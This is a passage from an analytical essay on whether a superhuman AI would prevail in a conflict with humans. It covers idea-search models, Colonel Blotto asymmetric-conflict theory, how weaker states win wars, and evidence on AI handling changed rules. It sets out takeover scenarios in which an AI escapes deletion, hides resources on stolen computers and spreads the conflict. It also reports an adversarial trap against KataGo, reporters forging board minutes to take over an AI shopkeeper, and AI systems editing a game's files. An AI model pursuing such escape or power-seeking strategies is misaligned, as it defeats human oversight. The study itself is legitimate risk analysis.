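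The shape of the distribution of idea quality affects how much better the AI's best idea is, but not how often the AI has the best one. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) discusses a contest, introduced by Fullerton and McAfee in 1999, in which each player's chance of having the best idea equals their share of all the ideas. If an AI has 10,000 ideas and its opponents have 100 of the same average quality and spread, the AI has the best one 99 percent of the time.

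Having the best idea is less of an advantage when an adequate one would do. Suppose ideas must meet some standard to count, and one side has 100 ideas while its rival has 10,000. If one idea in ten is good enough, the side with 100 will almost certainly have one that works, and the rival's extra 9,900 add little. If only one in 1,000 is good enough, the side with 100 has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, while the side with 10,000 almost always does. If none is good enough, more searching doesn't help. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel argues that this last case is common because many problems have no dramatically better solution.

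So far, each side in the model can tell which of its ideas is best. Suppose instead that a side's ratings of its ideas have a correlation of *r* with their true worth. Part of the top-rated idea's rating is then due to luck, and its expected true worth is *r* times what it would be with perfect judgment. The top-rated of ten ideas has an expected worth of 1.23 if *r* = 0.8, slightly more than the 1.16 for the top-rated of 10,000 ideas if *r* = 0.3. A general staff with good judgment could therefore in principle beat a machine that has a thousand times as many ideas but poor judgment.

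Work on AI scientists gives some sense of how hard it is to judge new ideas. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had language models propose methods for 12 scientific tasks and trained another model to screen the proposals. When the screening model discarded half of them, it kept 82 percent of the most useful 5 percent. If ratings and usefulness both followed bell curves, that would correspond to an *r* of about 0.4, and choosing from 10,000 ideas would be no better than choosing from ten with perfect judgment. The screening model had learned from the tested results of more than 40,000 other proposals for the same tasks. Language models without that training were worse judges, even after seeing four similar proposals and their results. No comparable set of tested rule changes exists for training a model to judge ideas in a war between humans and machines.

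The model must also account for ideas that resemble one another. If the worth of any two ideas has a correlation of *c*, the expected advantage of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − *c*), because choosing among ideas cannot improve the part of their worth that they share. At *c* = 0.75, 10,000 ideas give an expected advantage of 1.93, less than the 2.51 from 100 independent ones.

| Number of ideas | Independent, judged perfectly | Judged at *r* = 0.8 | Judged at *r* = 0.3 | Correlated at *c* = 0.75, judged perfectly |
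|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

These corrections do not apply exactly to the heavy-tailed case, because a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has infinite variance, which leaves correlation undefined. But repetition still makes the best idea worse. If an AI's 10,000 ideas are really 100 ideas worded a hundred ways each, its best idea is only a tenth as good as the best of 10,000 different ideas would be.

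This complicates what Yudkowsky and Soares say about copying. A thousand copies of an AI can produce a thousand times as many ideas, but copies of the same mind are likely to think alike, and researchers have found today's models rather repetitive. Xu and colleagues show, under certain assumptions, that giving every attempt the same detailed information about a task makes the proposals less original and can make the best one worse. Identical copies would be excellent at carrying out a plan together because they would understand one another so well, but an AI would be better at finding the plan if its copies had different information or training. Generals who attended the same academy also tend to think alike, though the problem is milder in humans.

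### Whether "more inventive" assumes the conclusion

A general superhuman agent would presumably judge its ideas well and know how to vary them, so these corrections would take it less effort than they take current systems. But this follows from the definition of such an agent, and some critics suspect that the rest of the case does too. AISafety.info, a website about AI risk, uses "intelligence" for any traits that go into making effective decisions. If "more inventive" likewise means "better at finding moves that win", then the more inventive side wins by definition, all else being equal, and saying so adds no information about machines or war.

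In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes running into this problem after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had really defined power. Like Barak and Edelman, he notes that the most powerful people are not the best abstract thinkers. He thinks they owe their position largely to authority and trust, which lead many others to cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, also separate capability from power, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations.

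One reply is to take resources out of the definition of intelligence. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals without becoming any more intelligent. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, an online essay, therefore divides an agent's success at reaching its goals by the resources it uses. This addresses the case of the dictators, because their armies and ministries count as resources and lower their scores. It also weakens the case for the AI, because a side can be far more intelligent in this sense and still lose for lack of resources.

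Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* replies more bluntly that it does not matter whether anyone calls a program intelligent if it is building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. That settles the argument about the word "intelligent", but the critics doubt that the program would get that far.

Inventiveness seems better defined by things researchers could measure before any conflict, such as the number, quality and variety of an AI's ideas and how well it picks the good ones. The claim that the more inventive side would win would then be an empirical one that could turn out to be false. An AI might also score very unevenly on these measures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing minds on a single scale, building on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far below humans in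 others. Yudkowsky and Soares do not have in mind a savant that produces endless ideas but cannot tell which would work.

Patel's point about cooperation is harder to answer by redefining terms. A reader of his essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could work together without needing anyone's authority. This is a good reply when the copies can do the work themselves, but when a rule change depends on human consent, as it did when the ferry company sold shares to the town, the copies would still have to win people's trust or deceive them.

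### Learning unknown rules by thought and by trial

A side that thinks of a new move also has to know how the world will respond to it. In an open domain, nobody has written down the rules that determine the response, and the usual way to discover them is to try things. An AI planning something that nobody has done before might get only one attempt, however fast it thinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback to the store and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. Likewise, minds that think a thousand times faster than humans would not necessarily produce new technology a thousand times faster, since they would have to wait for experimental results.

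Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the delay would be much smaller than it seems, because a better thinker needs fewer experiments and can design quicker ones. It might also find the answer in existing observations. Their main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They think careful people had enough evidence to accept it before astronomers confirmed it with new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

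The history of Mercury's orbit also supports the other side, because it shows that existing data can lead to both the right answer and a convincing wrong one. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the same oddity in the orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. He had correctly predicted Neptune by similar reasoning, but Vulcan does not exist.

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in 2008, which a reader of Understanding AI quotes as an example of overstating what intelligence can do alone. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, perhaps as one hypothesis among several. That is a claim about having ideas, while trials mostly help in choosing between them. In the toy model, trials raise *r*.

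A limited number of trials also reduces the value of having many ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) studies organizations that must divide a fixed amount of testing among their ideas. More untested ideas help at first, with slowly diminishing returns, but beyond some point they add nothing. An AI that could test only a handful of rule changes against real opponents would face the same limit, unless it could rule out most of its ideas by reasoning.

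A more inventive AI could also choose plans that do not depend on what it doesn't know. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong post about chaos, noted that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, away from regions where its path becomes unpredictable. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI unsure how the world works could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works under all of them. They say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one programmed with Einstein's theory and one without, although hardly anyone doubted the theory by then. Kraus agrees that such methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans. A device that has to work under ten theories is also likely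 to need more parts and labor than one built for a single theory.

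## The view that open conflict favors whichever side is losing

The arguments so far depend on how humans and machines think, but research on unequal contests suggests that which side is losing may matter more. A side that expects to lose the existing contest has much more to gain from changing it than a side that expects to win, even if it is no cleverer than its opponent.

### The Colonel Blotto game

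Economists often study unequal contests with the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of troops among *n* equally valuable battlefields, without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and each commander tries to win as many as possible. Both plan perfectly, so the results show only the effect of troop numbers.

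Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, worked out what happens when one side has fewer troops. Let *q* be the weaker side's troops divided by the stronger side's. With three or more battlefields, the share that the weaker side can expect to win is:

- 0 when *q* is at most 1/*n*
- 2/*n* − 2/(*n*²*q*) when *q* is between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/*n*
- *q*/2 when *q* is at least 2/*n*

A more complicated formula covers the narrow range between 1/*n* and 1/(*n* − 1).

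Suppose the weaker side has 15,000 troops and the stronger side has 100,000, so *q* is 0.15. With six battlefields, the stronger side can send more than 16,000 troops to each and win them all. With seven, an equal split puts about 14,300 on each, fewer than the weaker side's whole army. If ties go to the stronger side, its best plan is to send 15,000 to each of six battlefields and the remaining 10,000 to the seventh, which it picks at random. The weaker side should send all 15,000 of its troops to one battlefield, also picked at random. It picks the battlefield with 10,000 defenders a seventh of the time, so on average it wins a seventh of a battlefield, or about 2 percent of the total.

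| Battlefields | Average number the weaker side wins | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 6.7% |
| 14 | 1.05 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The weaker side's share of battlefields won stops rising at 14 battlefields. With 20, the stronger side has an average of 5,000 troops on each. The weaker side leaves each battlefield empty 85 percent of the time, so it contests about three of them, also with an average of 5,000 troops on each, and wins half of those. With 40 battlefields, it would contest six and win three, which is the same share. Adding battlefields saves the weaker side from certain defeat, but it still wins far fewer than the stronger side.

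In *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) call this random abandonment of battlefields a "guerrilla warfare" strategy. In the laboratory games of *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), human players with fewer resources left some battlefields empty at random, as the theory predicts.

These results assume that commanders can split their forces as finely as they like. Dziubiński (2025) solved many unequal cases with indivisible units in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, but not the case of 15 units against 100 on ten battlefields.

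The value of new fronts also depends on what counts as winning. If the side with 15,000 troops needs a majority of 20 battlefields, it has no chance, because the stronger side can put 5,000 on every one and lose at most two. The weaker side does much better if it needs only one victory while its opponent must hold everywhere, as a government must against terrorists. The stronger side can put 15,000 troops on each of only six battlefields, so if the weaker side sends its whole army to one of the 20 at random, it wins at least 70 percent of the time. An AI that needs only one copy of itself to escape deletion might be in this position, and so might humans who need only one working way to shut an AI down.

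Extra fronts matter less when battles depend partly on luck. Kovenock and Roberson also describe a version of the game in which a side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the troops there. The side with 15,000 troops then wins an average of 13 percent of the battlefields (15/115), whether there are six or 600. Opening new fronts helps in the original game because even a slight local superiority guarantees victory.

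### Who opens new fronts

In the basic game, the number of battlefields is fixed. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) lets both players add battlefields before the fighting starts. The weaker player adds them if the gap in resources exceeds a threshold, and the stronger player never adds any.

Roberson's formula suggests why, since the weaker side's share rises with *n* only while *q* is below 2/*n*. With ten battlefields, a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources would gain from adding battlefields, but a side with a quarter of them would not. More battlefields therefore help a side that is losing badly but not one that is only somewhat behind.

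The weaker side can also exploit the stronger side's past choices. In *Managing asymmetric conflict*, Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues (2005) model an incumbent, such as a government or a dominant firm, whose earlier investments commit it to preparing for certain kinds of attack. A challenger with few resources can see what those are and attack in some other way. For example, if a country has spent its defense budget on a wall, a challenger could attack by sea before the country can build a navy.

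However, some kinds of strength are not divided among fronts. Kovenock and Roberson consider what they call infrastructure, such as a command center or a new weapons system, which serves every battlefield for a single cost. In their example, only one side can buy it, and it is cheaper than supplying each battlefield separately. The other side's expected gain, after costs, is zero. The buyer's expected gain grows with the number of battlefields because the same purchase covers them all. A side with this kind of strength could want more fronts even when already ahead.

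### How weaker states have won wars

The game shows what perfect planners would do, but real armies have also beaten much stronger opponents. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied unequal wars fought between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War dataset. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as unequal if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its troops would just qualify. The United States outmatched North Vietnam by about 49 to 1.

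The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and it won more often as time went on. Arreguín-Toft thinks the way the two sides' strategies interact explains this. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its army. An indirect strategy attacks its will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, avoiding the pitched battles it would lose. The stronger side does it through what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly by attacking civilians.

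The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which one side's strategy was direct and the other's indirect. These mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. Their share of unequal wars rose from 6 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950, which fits the rise in victories by weaker sides.

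Arreguín-Toft's percentages for each half-century imply only 22 mismatched wars out of 170, so one different outcome would move the 63 percent figure by four or five points. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That seems fair if the weaker side only wanted to survive, but too generous to the weaker side if it wanted more.

His treatment of bombing is a more serious problem. A bombing campaign could count as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after damage reports had cast doubt on whether the bombing worked. A campaign that succeeded quickly would be less likely to meet that test, so the coding makes indirect attacks look less effective than they may have been.

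Wars in which the strategies changed were also hard to classify. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the Boers turned to guerrilla warfare and the British responded by putting civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Arreguín-Toft coded the whole war as matched, based on its last phase. He argues that this method makes his theory harder to confirm, because it leaves out the failures of strong states that had the means to change strategy. When he counted each phase separately, the weaker side won 78 percent of the mismatched phases and 23 percent of the matched ones.

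In *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a review of the later book, Souva (2007) points out that states do not choose strategies at random. Mountains, weapons, leaders and forms of government all influence the choice, and some could also affect who wins. He also complains that the book combines the two kinds of mismatch, so readers cannot tell how often guerrilla warfare fails. Arreguín-Toft accepts that his data can show only a correlation and that the records of many civil and colonial wars are incomplete.

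The political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation in 1975. He argued that a weak state is usually fighting for survival and a strong one is not, so the strong state's public or elites eventually tire of the war. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital, and that Mack's theory does not explain why weaker sides have won increasingly often.

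Mack's general idea gets some support from a variant of Colonel Blotto in which troops that stay at home are still worth something (Roberson and Kvasov, *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, 2008). In the 20-battlefield example, if winning all 20 were worth as much to either side as having 480,000 troops available for other purposes, the stronger side would commit only 60,000 of its 100,000 troops, and the weaker side's expected share would rise from 7.5 to 12.5 percent. If winning all 20 were worth more than about 1.3 million troops, the stronger side would commit everyone and the weaker side's share would fall back to 7.5 percent.

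If humans and AI both believed that their survival was at stake, neither would tire of the war and withdraw, so the record of great powers giving up on small wars would be a poor guide. Guerrillas also need a place to hide, a population that will support them and an enemy with some restraint. When the Russian Empire fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in the nineteenth century, it made no headway against raiders who vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery, and the resistance soon collapsed. An AI that did not care about the forest or the people in it might do the same much sooner.

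### Which side is the weaker one

If open conflict favors the losing side, it could favor either humans or AI, depending on which is losing. An AI that had just begun to act on its own would probably have some computing time, perhaps a little money, and no army. Humans would own nearly everything else. The AI would lose a direct contest over, say, control of a data center, so it would gain from spreading the conflict across more companies, countries and kinds of attack than its opponents could handle.

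If the AI later had its own power plants, factories and robots, humans would become the side that could not win the existing contest, and they would gain from opening new fronts that the AI had to defend. With ten battlefields, Roberson's formula implies that either side gains from extra fronts only when its opponent has more than five times its resources.

Some of the disagreement about open conflict may therefore come from people imagining different stages of it. Someone who pictures a program escaping from a laboratory will think an open world helps the AI, while someone imagining the last free humans facing an automated army will see it as the humans' only hope. Both could be right, although the weaker side's share under the formula is small in either case.

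The reversal might be less complete than these numbers suggest, because much of an AI's strength would be infrastructure in Kovenock and Roberson's sense. Once it had written a good program for defending one network, it could run that program on every network it controlled. New fronts would strain its robots and power supplies but hardly its software, so humans would do best to open fronts where the AI needed something it could not copy.

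The Colonel Blotto game also makes each new battlefield as valuable as the old ones, but in practice a losing side might open a front that its opponent could safely ignore. Both players also always know about every battlefield, so the game leaves out unawareness, where one side has never thought of a possible move. In the example with 15,000 troops against 100,000, a seventh battlefield that both sides can see gives the weaker side 2 percent of the total. If the stronger side does not know about the seventh battlefield, the weaker side can take it with a single platoon and get one-seventh of the total, or 14 percent. The losing side has a stronger motive to look for such places, but that does not make it better at finding them. A more inventive AI could keep finding them after it had pulled ahead.

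Both players in Roberson's game also know which of them is weaker. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) analyze a similar game in which one player's resources are public and the other's are private. An AI running on stolen computers would have private resources of this kind. Humans might then believe they were winning, and keep trying to preserve the existing contest, after they had become the side that needed to change it.

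## How AI systems perform when someone else changes the rules

A losing side gains from changing the contest only if its opponent copes badly with the change. Optimists about human prospects have long expected AI to cope badly, with good reason, since small changes to a game often ruined a game-playing program's play. The evidence for this weakness is still fairly strong where people set out to mislead an AI, but for games and puzzles it is much weaker than it was even a year ago.

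### Altered chess and a blind spot in Go

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) studied nine altered versions of chess. One version banned castling, and another let players capture their own pieces. A grandmaster could read either change in a few seconds and immediately play a decent game, but the researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each version.

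AlphaZero's retraining for new versions of chess shows less than it seems to. The researchers wanted to know which versions would make good games, so they had no reason to test the ordinary chess program without retraining. With the new rules in its simulator, that program would still have calculated legal moves correctly, though its estimates of who was ahead would have been out of date. Retraining was also much easier for AlphaZero than it would be for an army whose enemy has just changed tactics.

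A more striking failure came in Go, where the official rules did not change. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a free Go program. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to play better than any human.

The attacking program beat KataGo, a leading Go program, with a trap. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker let KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trap and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The trap also worked against other leading Go programs.

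This is probably the optimists' best example from a closed game, since a person beat a superhuman machine with an idea he could understand and carry out himself. But another machine found the idea, by practicing extensively against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats. Humans in a conflict with an AI could do the same only if they had a copy of it, or something very similar, to practice on.

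The weakness was also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses: training KataGo on examples of the trap, training attackers and defenders against each other over many rounds, and replacing the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the original attack, but none held against newly trained attackers, even though the researchers knew roughly what the weakness was. Most of the new attackers found variants of the same trap.

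### Rule changes in Monopoly and poker

SAIL-ON, a program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, studied surprises like the strange opponent that KataGo faced without warning. Its subject was open-world novelty, meaning a change in an environment's rules, objects or goals that an AI was not trained on. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe GNOME, a simulator they first demonstrated in 2020 and used to test SAIL-ON's AI players at Monopoly.

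One team writes the rule changes, and other teams build the players without knowing what will change or when. In a tournament of, say, 40 games, the first nine follow the ordinary rules and the other 31 follow altered ones. The player is not allowed to stop to retrain.

Some seemingly trivial changes matter a good deal. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own both Park Place and Boardwalk before building on either. If the experimenters turn only Boardwalk lime green, it becomes its own color group, and its owner can build there immediately. Nothing important changes if they turn both properties lime green. Adding a third die has subtler effects. Boardwalk is two squares beyond Park Place, so a player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk on the next roll. With three dice, the lowest roll is three, so the chance is zero, and owning neighboring properties is worth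 less.

In one demonstration using Monopoly, the experimenters turned every property green except Park Place and Boardwalk, which stayed blue. None of the players could adapt, including one that used machine learning. Often two players each bought one of the blue properties and neither would sell to the other. Since everyone kept collecting $200 per lap, the game could go on forever.

SAIL-ON distinguishes detecting a change, characterizing it and adapting to it. Suppose the experimenters load one of the dice. A player detects the change by noticing that the rolls look wrong, characterizes it by working out that the die favors sixes, and adapts by buying the properties that the loaded die makes more valuable. A single score would not separate these abilities. A player might notice the change without knowing how to respond, or win more often only because the new rules happened to suit its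 old habits. GNOME therefore requires a yes-or-no signal when the player is confident that something has changed, and measures adaptation separately by comparing the share of games won before and after the change. The experimenters also record the share won near the end of the tournament, because a player may need several games to adjust.

Detecting a rule change is useful by itself in a conflict, because a commander who suspects one can at least keep a reserve, like the defender who suspects a hidden track.

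*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) measures how fixed strategies, which cannot learn, perform when a game changes. It covers 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 altered sets of payoffs, and ten poker strategies under five altered sets of rules.

In the researchers' basic Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 6 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator nothing. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 did not change the results. When the researchers instead gave a lone cooperator 15,200 points and a lone defector 1,110, the more cooperative strategies came out ahead. Players that always cooperated or always defected averaged from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs, where 0.5 is an even result. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates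 at first and then copies the opponent's last move, scored about the same under nearly all the payoffs.

Most of the poker changes had little effect. The most disruptive one made players exchange hands before the showdown, which shifted the average result by about 9 percentage points. A strategy that bet at random held up best on average.

Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that even highly optimized strategies can be surprisingly fragile, but the poker strategies they tested were far from optimized. Before any rule change, a player that bet at random took about 76 percent of the money against one of the most elaborate strategies, so these strategies had little skill to lose. The two players' scores also always add up to 1, so the average over all strategies stays at 0.5 under any rules. A rule change can therefore hurt one strategy only by helping another, and a side that changes the rules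 blindly may hurt itself.

### Games without instructions

None of these experiments involved a modern general-purpose model, which can reason about a rule it has just discovered. The best evidence on such models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of hundreds of turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games have no instructions and no stated rules or goals. A player has to press buttons, see what happens, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The benchmark tracks both the levels a player completes and the number of actions it takes, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

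Every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch, according to Research & Development World. The scores then rose very quickly.

| When (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
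| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The summer scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent score on November 18. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score and Claude Fable 5.2's score come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other kind also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features alone roughly tripled GPT-5.6's score. With both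 features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to the surrounding software. That objection is reasonable for comparisons between companies, since each can tune its own harness, but it matters less for a conflict, in which an AI would presumably run in whatever setup suited it best. Human players also remember their recent thoughts, so the setup that preserves the AI's reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people.

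ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in a run that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer on average. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the median for each level covers only those who finished. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still separate humans from AI even after AI learned to win.

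ARC Prize also says that humans can solve all of the games, but that does not mean a typical person can. Results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* vary widely, and in one game only two testers finished all six levels, while at least three got no further than the first.

Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and the sequence of moves it planned. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to what SAIL-ON calls characterizing and adapting, and Astra did it within a single game, without retraining. This seems hard to reconcile with Roli and colleagues' claim that a program is limited to the objects and relations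 its designers gave it, although they could reply that the notation was implicit in Astra's training.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test detection in the same way, because a player knows from the start that it does not know the rules. In game theory terms, the player is uncertain rather than unaware, unlike the defender who had never thought of the goat track. A model that explores very well when the rules are unknown from the start might still miss a change to something it takes for granted.

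The games also have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. No one in the games changes the rules in response to what the player has learned. ARC Prize plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### A shopkeeper and its customers

People who want something from an AI are a harder test than a maze. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI chose the stock, set prices and messaged with customers, while humans did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them items, including tungsten cubes, at a loss.

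Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the experimenters moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. They let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and gave it a web browser, customer-tracking software, and an AI boss named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways fell by half, and weekly losses became rare.

Seymour Cash may not deserve much credit. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective measures was a routine one, requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

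Customers could still fool Claudius by inventing new situations. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AIs were ready to sign until someone mentioned that a 1958 law bans onion futures. During a vote on the boss's name, Claudius believed another employee who said, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". The name then became "Big Mihir", after an employee called Mihir, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was the head of the business. The organizers had to step in to restore Seymour Cash as boss.

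The most thorough defeat was at The Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic let reporters try both versions of the shop. The columnist Joanna Stern reported in December 2025 that her colleagues persuaded Claudius to make everything free. It gave away a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing", ordered a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. When the organizers brought in Seymour Cash to restore order, a reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. The two AIs accepted the documents and made the stock free again.

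Using only messages and a fake document, the reporters changed who was in charge of the shop and what the business was for. This was a rule change in the full sense, rather than better haggling within the shop's rules. It supports the optimists more directly than any of the game experiments, because the people involved had no special training and the AI was a general model of a kind that could already write software and discuss company law.

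There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Anthropic suspects that many of the errors came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI fighting humans would presumably be less eager to please them. It might still believe a forged document, since that depends on how well it can check facts, but it would be less inclined to. Second, the customers, who were Anthropic staff, kept trying tricks for months and faced no penalty when one failed.

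Andon Labs has since given newer models larger jobs. In April 2026 it put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged permits, suppliers and job advertisements competently. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, apparently because earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000.

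In late November, Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The five businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales in total but lost about $203 each.

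Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and the losses are hard to interpret without a human comparison group. Nobody was trying to cheat these agents, so the trial does not show whether newer models would detect the reporters' forgeries. It does suggest that discovering hidden rules and getting strangers to agree to something are different skills. A side needs the second skill to bring in allies or new stakes.

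### Which weaknesses have lasted

Narrow systems such as AlphaZero had to be retrained for every new set of rules, but that limitation has largely disappeared. A general model can now learn an unfamiliar game while playing it, and its score at doing so rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in less than eight months. Humans therefore can't count on beating a future AI simply by presenting it with unfamiliar rules.

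The weakness to deliberate deception has been harder to fix. It appeared in KataGo, a narrow Go program, and in Claudius, a general model running a shop, and repairs only partly worked in both. New attackers still beat KataGo about two years after the first attack. The second version of Claudius gave far fewer discounts than the first, but a forged document was enough to empty its shelves. There are too few results to calculate a rate of improvement like the one for ARC-AGI-3, and those from the shop are already a year old.

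One likely reason for the difference is that a puzzle stays the same while a model's developers work on it, whereas a deceiver can look for a new trick as soon as the old one fails. An AI company can also generate millions of puzzles with known answers, but it can't easily generate every lie a clever reporter might think of.

Humans could therefore still have a chance against a stronger AI if they could practice against it. The Go researchers had a copy of KataGo that never learned, and the reporters had an AI shopkeeper that kept serving them after they had robbed it. But an AI at war could change its passwords, stop answering messages, or treat every later document from the same people as a forgery. Its opponents would have to find a trick that worked the first time, or rehearse on a captured copy and hope the original had not changed since.

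## How AI systems change the rules themselves

In the tests so far, the surprises came from people or other programs. AI systems have produced surprises of their own since at least 1981, when a program called Eurisko designed a fleet of imaginary spaceships that won a national wargaming tournament. More recent systems have edited the files of a game they were losing, and have broken into real companies' computers during security tests. These cases show that AI systems will act outside the game their designers had in mind, but many of the cases took little inventiveness.

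### Eurisko's fleets

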